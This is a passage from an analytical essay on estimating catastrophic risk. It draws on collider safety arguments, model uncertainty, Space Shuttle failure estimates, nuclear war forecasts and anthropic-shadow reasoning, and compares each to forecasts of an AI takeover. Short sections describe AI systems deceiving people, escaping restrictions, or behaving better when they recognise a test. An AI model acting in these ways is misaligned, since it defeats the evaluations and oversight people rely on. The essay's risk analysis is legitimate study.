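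The danger from neutral black holes depends on the distance over which extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to destroy it before the solar system ended. If the distance is greater, the Earth might be in danger, but so would white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. Black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The survival of these stars rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so the two arguments overlap and leave no dangerous case. Wherever the physics was uncertain, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

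Their paper gives no probability and concludes that there is no significant risk. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

It is hard to believe that any human argument is reliable enough to support a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰. Model uncertainty is the chance that the argument or calculation behind an estimate is itself wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include it:

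total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The report looks solid, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The total risk is then:

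(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

This is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. In a million experiments with equally good reports, about 1,000 of the reports would be flawed, and we should expect one of those 1,000 experiments to end in catastrophe. The 999,000 experiments with sound reports would add only about a thousandth of an expected catastrophe. A more precise calculation that lowered the report's figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

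A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. The strangelet argument of Dar and his co-authors takes about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument.

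Nuclear weapons designers made a serious error of this kind in 1954. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands, to yield 6 to 7 megatons. It yielded 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and much of the energy came from a reaction of the heavier form that the designers had left out of their calculations. Fallout exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation, as Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, and a Japanese fisherman died.

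The designers of Castle Bravo were experts who knew the stakes and understood the basic physics, but they still got the yield wrong by a factor of more than two. An error that large would have exceeded the lowest safety factor for the atmosphere, 1.6, although no bomb came near the temperature at which that factor applied. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed the worst wherever they were uncertain, but this protects only against uncertainties people know about. The Castle Bravo designers had not realized that the heavier lithium mattered.

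Corrections to a safety argument can also be flawed. Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since nobody would be here to discuss it if the Earth had been destroyed. They adjusted for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues cite this as fixing a real flaw in the safety case, but Kent argues in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the fix contains a fundamental error.

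One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, because nobody can be completely sure that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, keeping hold of the pencil is just as likely to end it. A harder problem is how to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed. They thought few people had any idea how large that risk was for the LHC, and wanted more work on it before anyone relied on the safety report.

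They may have been too pessimistic here. If an engineer's proof that a bridge will hold contains a mistake, the bridge usually holds anyway. When a safety argument fails, we return to the risk estimate we would have had without it, which for the LHC was already very low. Giddings and Mangano also reduced the problem by using several arguments, so if Hawking was wrong about black hole evaporation, the argument from white dwarfs still stands.

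### What AI takeover lacks by comparison

The physicists had an accepted theory that had passed so many tests that they could use it to calculate what would happen at temperatures nobody had ever produced. No comparable theory predicts which goals an AI system will acquire in training or how capable it must be to overpower a government, so Christiano's argument depends on judgments about both.

The collider physicists also had a natural experiment, because cosmic rays that hit nuclei cause much the same kind of collision as a collider. The arrival of humans among mammoths only resembles the arrival of superhuman AI. The closest thing to a trial for AI is the record of weaker systems, but the collider debate illustrates why such a record may not show that a more powerful system is safe. An earlier experiment at CERN had already produced as many collisions between heavy nuclei as RHIC would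 in a century, but at lower energy. Dar and colleagues did not consider this sufficient, because the danger might begin only at RHIC's energy.

Worst-case assumptions don't help with AI either. In physics they led to a small upper limit on the risk, but if we assume the worst about an AI system's goals, abilities and opportunities, takeover is certain.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the lack of objective probabilities a difference of degree. People often have to make decisions using rough expert judgments, and doing nothing is also a decision. The paper also argues that AI differs from cases where a tiny probability of an enormous disaster is used to justify almost anything, because the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That is a good reason to take the warnings seriously, but it does not show that the claimed probabilities are right.

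Sceptics therefore can't claim the confidence physicists had about the LHC. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that the chance of a takeover within three years is 0.01%, but admits a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, she falls back on the 1% from Davidson's method. Her total is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%, eleven times her original figure.

Model uncertainty can lower high estimates as well as raise low ones, as Ord and colleagues note, although they wrote about risks that experts considered tiny. Suppose a reader thinks Christiano's reasoning supports his September estimate of 15% for three years, but gives that reasoning only an even chance of being sound. If the reader falls back on the same 1% when it is unsound, the total is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 1%, or 8%. Christiano's 15% presumably already includes his own doubts, so this adjustment is only for readers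 who have more doubts than he does. An estimate built from several steps, such as Joseph Carlsmith's, can go wrong at any step, and the errors can make the result too low or too high.

Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess a risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two teams then criticize each other's work. They also suggest checking whether the same reasoning correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. This check was of little use for colliders, because a strangelet could not have consumed only part of the Earth. AI systems do fail in smaller ways, so both sides could predict how often these failures will happen and how serious they will be.

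## The Space Shuttle's failure estimates

From April 1981, NASA's Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew, though it had small failures during those years. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, Challenger broke apart after launch and its seven astronauts died. People inside and outside NASA had already estimated the chance of such a loss, and their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. The Shuttle then flew for another 25 years, which was long enough to show which estimates were closer.

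### One in 100 or one in 100,000

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, gives two estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

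Engineers also disagreed with one another about the chance of a main engine failure. Those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Management again estimated 1 in 100,000.

Feynman estimated the risk of engine failure from the test record, which showed about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so that is one surprise in 500 missions for each engine. Having three engines made a failure more likely, but the Shuttle could survive some failures, and he concluded that nobody could justify putting the risk from the engines below 1 in 500, even before counting the problems that engineers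 knew about and had not solved.

Earlier rockets provided a base rate for failures of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Louis Ullian, the officer responsible for launch safety, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets carried no crew. They wrote that the probability of success on a crewed vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

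Management's figure had little support. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) reports that NASA told its risk analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data, and that these experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without any formal analysis. The agency also had a reason to distrust calculated risks, because early ones had overstated the danger. In the Apollo programme, analysts had assumed pessimistic failure rates for each subsystem and calculated such a low chance of success that NASA turned away from the method.

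### What 24 safe flights could support

After 24 flights without a loss, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper bound of 3/24, or 12.5%, on the risk of loss per flight. NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss to lower that bound to 1 in 100,000.

The safe flights favoured management's figure only slightly. They were almost certain if the risk was management's 1 in 100,000 and had a 79% chance if it was the engineers' 1 in 100, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.27. The loss of Challenger was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure. An observer who found management's figure 100 times as credible as the engineers' before the first flight should have found the engineers' figure about eight times as credible as management's after the 25th.

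NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had lost 2 Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 67. If the risk had been a constant 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

The engineers had been too optimistic as well, at least about the early years. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned in thirty years to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. It put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). A newspaper report reproduced by collectSPACE cites a NASA study with slightly higher estimates, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next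 16.

By the newspaper's figures, NASA had about a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. The ceiling of 12.5%, which must have looked absurdly high in 1985, was close to the truth. The safe record even favored the wrong estimate, since it was about ten times as likely under the engineers' 1 in 100 as under a risk of 1 in 10. These hindsight figures may be somewhat high, because they imply between two and three losses in the first 25 flights and there was one. But they would have to be about 10,000 times too high for management's estimate to be right.

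Hamlin found that NASA's growing experience barely reduced the risk over the first 25 flights, because nobody was fixing the main causes. The risk then fell in steps, mostly after the two accidents, and ended almost ten times lower than it began. It also rose at least once, by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam insulation to the fuel tank and more debris hit the spacecraft.

### Building a probability from parts

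After Challenger, NASA gradually adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method for estimating how often a complex system will fail when the whole system has failed too rarely to estimate this from its record. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explained that analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. They then break each possible accident into events for which they have some data.

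An event tree follows a chain of events forward from the first thing that goes wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of foam hits the heat shield hard on one flight in five. One such hit in 20 knocks off a tile, and one missing tile in ten lets the heat of re-entry burn through to something vital. The chance of losing the Shuttle this way is:

1/5 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could produce it. Each joint between the booster's segments had two rubber O-rings to keep in the hot gas, with the second as a backup. If each ring fails once in 100 flights and the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight once in 10,000. When any one of several faults is enough to cause the accident, analysts add the probabilities, which is approximately correct if they are small.

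Assuming that failures are independent is dangerous, because one cause can disable both a part and its backup. If a tenth of each ring's failures come from a cause that disables both rings, the two fail together about once in 1,000 flights, more than ten times as often as the first calculation suggests. The boosters had such a weakness because the joint bent as the pressure rose after ignition, which opened the gap that the first ring had to seal and could lift the second ring out of place.

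The failure rates come from tests, past flights, similar equipment and expert judgment. Analysts combine these sources using Bayes' theorem, so an expert's guess about a new pump counts for less once the pump has run for a thousand hours. They also carry the uncertainty in each rate through to the final result. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues put the risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 85 per flight, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. By then, NASA had lost 2 Shuttles in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65. The analysts already knew about both accidents, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence that their method works.

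The method's main weakness is that it covers only the causes somebody has thought of. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that its risk estimates are therefore systematically too low, especially for new systems. Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much too low. Just before the Challenger flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. The first full assessment of American nuclear reactors predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Worldwide, there have been three in about 15,000 years, four times the predicted rate, and two of them happened in ways the assessment had not covered.

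Ord and colleagues could only guess at the risk that remains when a safety argument is flawed, but engineers have enough history with rockets and reactors to estimate it. Everett and Dezfuli suggest starting with an estimate of the whole system's risk, based on similar systems, and checking the detailed analysis against it. Launch vehicle failure rates have never fallen much below 1 in 200, so if an analysis of a new rocket gives 1 in 10,000, the analysts have most likely missed something.

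### How burnt O-rings came to look safe

A precursor event is a smaller failure that shares some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Precursors happen more often than catastrophes, so they provide data before the first one. The risk from a precursor is how often it occurs multiplied by the chance that it turns into a disaster. If hot gas burned an O-ring on one flight in ten, a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing the Shuttle would require that no more than one burnt ring in 10,000 led to disaster. Nobody understood the burning well enough to know whether that was true. According to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, the risk analyst Stan Kaplan later showed that the near misses before Challenger could have revealed a much higher risk than NASA estimated.

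NASA had plenty of warning. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, found that neither the agency nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened where the designers had calculated it would close. In January 1978, Marshall engineers warned in a memo of leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". Their chief sent a second, stronger memo a year later, and investigators found no reply to it. On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned more than a millimetre into a ring. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight.

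As more rings came back damaged, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. On one flight, gas burned a third of the way through a ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that a safety factor is a margin against unexpected loads on a part that is working as designed. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected traffic, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. The rings were not supposed to burn at all, and the damage varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood.

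Officials also had a formula for predicting the damage, but they had fitted it to scattered data. Some measurements were twice the formula's value, so a burn twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising.

The evening before the launch, engineers warned that the cold might stop the rings from sealing. They did not have enough data to persuade the managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. By then, anyone who wanted to delay a flight had to prove it was dangerous, although the burnt rings should have put the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch.

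Feynman compared continuing to fly after the first O-rings burnt to playing Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little comfort before the next. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the decision and disagreed. She wrote that no one was playing Russian roulette, because the engineers' analyses and the successful flights had convinced them that it was safe to fly. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people accept a small departure from what the design allows, nothing terrible happens, and they then measure the next departure against this new standard.

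Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why this seemed reasonable at the time. Many parts had problems on every mission, so a burnt ring did not stand out. After a flight with damage, the next often had little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Unusually bad damage seemed to come from unusual conditions that would not recur. And once burnt rings were common, they seemed normal.

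NASA also had a launch schedule to keep. It stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to investigate a problem that the Shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers could have intervened, but they depended on analyses by the same teams that had already accepted the damage. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the reviewers could miss how serious the problem was even if nobody hid anything.

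Vaughan and Feynman both thought that NASA had relied on a run of safe flights instead of understanding the risks, but they disagreed about the managers. Feynman suspected that the managers might have exaggerated the Shuttle's safety to protect their funding, though he allowed that they might have believed their own figures. Vaughan's explanation fits the later history better. After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible and changed many procedures, but it repeated the pattern with the foam that fell from the fuel tank and hit the spacecraft.

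The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell had warned NASA about that foam in 1990. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell (2004) recalls that she and a student mapped the damage from 33 flights, found that technicians had glued some heat-shield tiles badly, and estimated the risk from the tiles at 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA thought this was too high. A contractor redid the analysis, counting tiles lost in flight instead of badly glued ones. The Shuttle had lost only one tile in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. It rose back to about 1 in 1,000 when two more tiles came off.

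In January 2003, foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch, and hot gas got into the wing during re-entry. Paté-Cornell had identified falling foam as a danger thirteen years earlier, but she did not predict this accident because she had not examined the panels on the front edge of the wing, where the foam struck. The day after the accident, NASA asked her for a copy of the report because it had lost its own.

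The right precursor is easier to pick out after an accident. If every flight has dozens of faults and nearly all are harmless, one more fault has a Bayes factor close to 1. The burnt rings deserved more weight than most faults because the design allowed for no burning, the backup was unreliable, and the vehicle could be destroyed if the seal failed completely. NASA knew all three facts by the end of 1982.

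### Testing a rocket and testing an AI system

Incidents in which AI systems deceive people or break out of restrictions could serve as precursors of a takeover. But the people who assess AI lack tests as reliable as those the Shuttle's engineers had. The engineers could fire an engine on a test stand, fill a booster casing with water until it bent, or cut into an O-ring until it failed. Unlike an engine or an O-ring, an AI system may behave better when it recognises a test, as Christiano warned.

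Testing parts separately was not enough for the Shuttle either. In both accidents, a fault in one part damaged another. Gas from a booster burned into the fuel tank in the first, and foam from the tank broke the wing in the second. Benjamin and colleagues note that tests of single subsystems tend to miss such interactions, and that testing the whole vehicle often enough to find rare ones would cost too much. A takeover would also depend on interactions, for example between a model's goals, a company's security and the people who trust the model's work.

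A risk assessment also needs failure rates, and nobody has measured how often training produces an AI system that seeks power. Analysts can still break a takeover into steps and estimate the probability of each. Those estimates would come mostly from judgment, as the 1 in 100,000 figure for the boosters did, but others can dispute them if the forecaster explains each one.

NASA was also able to try again after losing two crews. It found the causes, redesigned the parts and resumed flying, and most of what it knows about the risk of the early flights comes from those two accidents. An AI takeover might allow no second try. People would then have to judge the risk with the sort of evidence NASA had in 1985: a short safe record, some ambiguous precursors and the experience of other rockets. That evidence was good enough to discredit an estimate of 1 in 100,000, but hardly good enough to distinguish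 a risk of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10. People judging the risk from AI don't even have the experience of similar systems to draw on.

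## The years without nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Nobody can rehearse a nuclear war the way engineers can run a rocket engine until it fails. Whether a nuclear war happens depends on what leaders decide under pressure and how their opponents react. An AI takeover would also depend partly on such decisions, which makes nuclear war a closer comparison than a collider or a spacecraft.

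Laplace's rule, applied to 81 years without a nuclear war, gives a 1/83 chance, or 1.2%, of one in the next year. The record fits lower figures just as well. If the risk had been a constant 1% a year, the chance of going 81 years without a war would have been 44%, and at 0.1% a year it would have been 92%. Only much higher risks fit badly, such as 5% a year, at which the chance would have been under 2%.

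Few analysts use 1.2% as their final estimate. Laplace's rule gives the same answer for a single warhead fired at a ship as for a war that destroys hundreds of cities, because neither has happened since 1945, although the second must be less likely. The estimate also depends on the starting date, doubling to 2.4% if we include 1945 as a year with a nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) doubts that 1945 is relevant today, partly because Japan didn't know the bomb existed, so the threat of it could not have forced a surrender. Laplace's rule also treats 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, as no more dangerous than any other year.

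### From crisis to launch

Forecasters can use more of what people know by splitting the path to war into steps, as engineers do with the path to an accident. In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, the Stanford engineer Hellman (2012) did this for a single route, in which an event starts a crisis involving Cuba, the crisis becomes serious, someone uses a nuclear weapon, and the conflict grows into a full-scale war.

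Hellman found three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), they were the American missiles sent to Turkey from 1961, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis, so he put the second step at one in three. He had no such data for the third step and chose 10–50%, based partly on what happened in 1962. Hellman arrived at a risk of full-scale war of 0.02–0.5% a year, which implies a range of 10–50% for the last step as well:

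low estimate: 6% × 1/3 × 10% × 10% = 0.02%

high estimate: 6% × 1/3 × 50% × 50% = 0.5%

The high estimate is 25 times the low one, and the whole difference comes from the two steps that have never happened.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) studies another route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. In the American system, officers investigate when one type of sensor picks up a signal. If a second type of sensor confirms it, they hold a higher-level conference, and if they are confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who may have anywhere from almost no time to half an hour to decide. From 1977 to 1983, the system produced between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year, and six alarms over the whole period led to a higher-level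 conference.

No false alarm has ever led to a launch, so the three authors applied the reasoning of Laplace's rule to the last steps, treating past alarms as trials. Their median estimate is a 0.9% risk of a mistaken launch each year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%. The top of the main range fits history poorly, since at a constant 7% a year the chance of 50 years without a mistaken launch would be less than 3%. Barrett and his co-authors put more weight on the ranges than on any single value.

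Estimating the risk of nuclear war step by step does not make people agree on it. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment asked 36 nuclear specialists, skilled forecasters and other experts to estimate how likely hypothetical crises were to escalate. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and could rise through five further levels to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis with China, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of such an attack differed by a factor of about 10²⁰.

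Differences in judgment multiply along a chain of steps. Giving each of five steps a 10% chance makes the chance of all five 1 in 100,000, while giving each 1% makes it 1 in 10 billion. The participants were also surprisingly sure which path an all-out war would follow. On average, they gave their own favourite a 70–75% chance, but for every crisis the group had at least five different favourites.

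### The 2024 survey

Another approach is to ask for the overall probability directly. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Respondents estimated the probability that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. A separate sample of 401 members of the American public gave a median of 10%.

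The middle half of the experts gave estimates from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15% to 2.3%. People with high estimates pointed to tensions between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates trusted deterrence and the rationality of leaders, and argued that killing 10 million people would take attacks on major cities. They also cited the absence of nuclear war since 1945, so their forecasts depend partly on that record.

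The table converts the survey medians to yearly rates by spreading them evenly up to 2045.

| Source | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Any use in war | 1.2% |
| Hellman | Full-scale war through a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
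| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

The estimates differ partly because they are for different events. A country could use one nuclear weapon without killing 10 million people, and Hellman covered only one of many routes to nuclear war. But the experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their estimates still differed by a factor of five.

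In an earlier survey, from 2005, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and most of them expected terrorists to carry it out. No attack occurred in that time. That outcome is only 1.2 times as likely if the true risk was 2% as if it was 20%, so it is only weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. In October 2025, a Harvard seminar, the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, presented the same medians as in 2024, 5% and 1%.

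### Lucky escapes or working safeguards

Many people who fear nuclear war cite near misses as evidence. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents, including the one actual nuclear war, in 1945. The other 59 may have risked nuclear war, but none led to it.

We can learn very little about the likelihood of nuclear war from the length of a list of near misses. One list has 59 incidents, or about 0.8 a year up to 2018. If we treat each as a trial, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 61 chance of leading to war, or 1.3% a year. Applying the rule to years without nuclear war up to 2018 gives almost the same figure. If historians discovered another 59 incidents, near misses would be twice as common but each would look half as dangerous, so the annual estimate would barely change. Barrett and his co-authors found a similar effect in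 their model, where cutting the number of false alarms reduced the estimated risk less than one might expect, because fewer harmless alarms also meant less evidence that alarms are harmless.

Near misses can therefore raise or lower an estimate only if we know something about how close they came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues did not try to judge this, because experts disagree so strongly. They cite Lewis and co-authors, who argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close, and Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had.

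Accounts differ on how close the best-known incident of the Cuban missile crisis came to a nuclear launch. American forces dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and the officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to permit the launch. In another, Arkhipov helped calm the captain down, but the submarine was never close to firing.

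Even when the facts are clear, people can read them in two ways. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. One could conclude that the world depended on one man's judgment that night, or that the Soviet system worked, since it had put a person there to use his judgment and he got it right.

The record does rule out one extreme, a substantial risk of war in every incident. If each of the 59 incidents had carried a 5% risk, the chance of escaping all of them would have been only 5%. At a risk of 0.1% each, it would have been 94%. But if three incidents had each carried a 20% risk and the rest had been harmless, it would have been 51%, so the record is compatible with a few extremely dangerous incidents. Nobody can rerun October 1962 to see how often it ends in war. The political scientist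 Bennett thinks a fuller list of close calls could help set a lower limit on nuclear risk, but that case studies can't produce precise estimates.

A near miss can also make the future safer. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. When Williams and colleagues asked how an accidental nuclear explosion before 2030 would change estimates of the risk of catastrophe, about half of the experts said they would raise theirs. But about 15% of participants would have lowered theirs, because such an accident might frighten governments into doing more to prevent a war.

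### When nobody is left to count

A more basic reason to distrust a clean record is that a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it, so every existing observer will find a past without one. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this makes people underestimate such risks, and used the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that observers cannot see because it would have prevented them from existing.

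In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, the volcano would erupt on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets that still had people, only 50, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. The true risk, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. The error grows as the chance of survival falls, and for disasters that nobody could survive, the three researchers would place no confidence in estimates from the historical record.

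Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that their argument leaves out part of the evidence. The example assumes we already know the risk is 50%. But we are trying to find out whether our planet is dangerous or safe, and long survival is evidence that it is safe.

Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets with a 50% risk of an eruption in each period, and 1,000 safe ones with a 1% risk. Again, people have a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. After ten periods, people remain on about three of the dangerous planets and 914 of the safe ones. Someone alive after ten periods should therefore be almost certain that she lives on a safe planet. Survivors see fewer eruptions than the risk on their planet would suggest, but most survivors live where the risk is low. Thomas shows that in a long record these two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a good guide to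 the true one.

Thomas supports this by imagining a Martian who studies Earth's history. Her existence doesn't depend on Earth's volcanoes, so nobody would object if she took Earth's survival as evidence that the volcanoes are fairly safe. A human who knows the same facts should draw the same conclusion. The reply is convincing, though he acknowledges that it rests partly on the disputed question of how people should reason about chance events that affect how many observers exist. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also rejects the correction.

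The dispute matters less for nuclear war, because many people would probably survive. With the same 50% risk as in the volcano example but a 90% chance that humanity survives, the true risk is only 1.06 times what survivors would infer from their past. The effect is larger if we count people instead of planets, because a disaster that killed half of humanity would leave half as many people to look back on it. The factor would then be 1.5, still far below 5.5.

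The same applies to an AI takeover. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%, which leaves a 75% chance that some people survive and gives a factor of about 1.2. Most survivors would presumably notice the takeover. The record of zero takeovers is weak evidence mainly because earlier AI systems could not have taken over, and the anthropic shadow weakens it only slightly further.

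### When the risk itself changes

Nuclear risk is concentrated in short periods. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the United States and Russia are in a crisis less than 0.2% of the time, but those periods account for about half of the risk of a mistaken launch. A day without a launch during a crisis is therefore far better evidence of safety than one in an ordinary year, but Laplace's rule gives them equal weight.

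The risk can also stay high for longer. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, wrote that the world had been playing nuclear Russian roulette about once every 15 years, but was now playing once a year for as long as the war in Ukraine lasted. With one bullet in six chambers, the annual risk rises from about 1.1% to 17%. Forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at only 0.35%, almost 50 times lower. One year without a nuclear war is weak evidence for the lower figure, because it is only 1.2 times as likely under that figure as under the higher one.

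People also act on such estimates, which makes them harder to test. The journalist Bob Woodward, whom the Carnegie Endowment cites, reported that an American intelligence assessment from autumn 2022 put the chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukrainian forces surrounded his troops in Kherson. American officials warned Moscow against using the weapons. The Russian troops withdrew before anyone could surround them, so nobody knows whether 50% was reasonable.

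The risk of nuclear war still changes with politics and technology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) pointed to three conflicts in the previous year that had carried a risk of nuclear escalation. The Bulletin's clock is a symbolic warning, not a probability, so the 2024 survey is more useful here because it asked how particular events would change people's forecasts. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 25% and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. The median expert also thought that six policies, including a crisis communications network for all nuclear powers, would together halve the risk.

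AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons do. A missile from the 1960s could still destroy a city, so we can learn about a crisis today from the Cuban one, but we can learn almost nothing about the AI systems of 2027 from those of the 1960s. People who forecast a takeover therefore have more reason to name the events that would change their estimates, as the nuclear experts did.

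## What forecasting panels say, and how they have scored

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on several threats to humanity, including AI, and has since put similar questions to other panels and to AI models. Many of the shorter-term questions now have answers, so we can check how well the forecasters predicted AI progress.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 172 questions ranged from the cost of hydrogen in 2024 to the chance of human extinction by 2100. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others. The organizers could not reward a correct forecast of extinction, so on the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. They hoped that careful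 people would arrive at similar answers, so that thinking carefully about a question would be the best way to predict what others would say.

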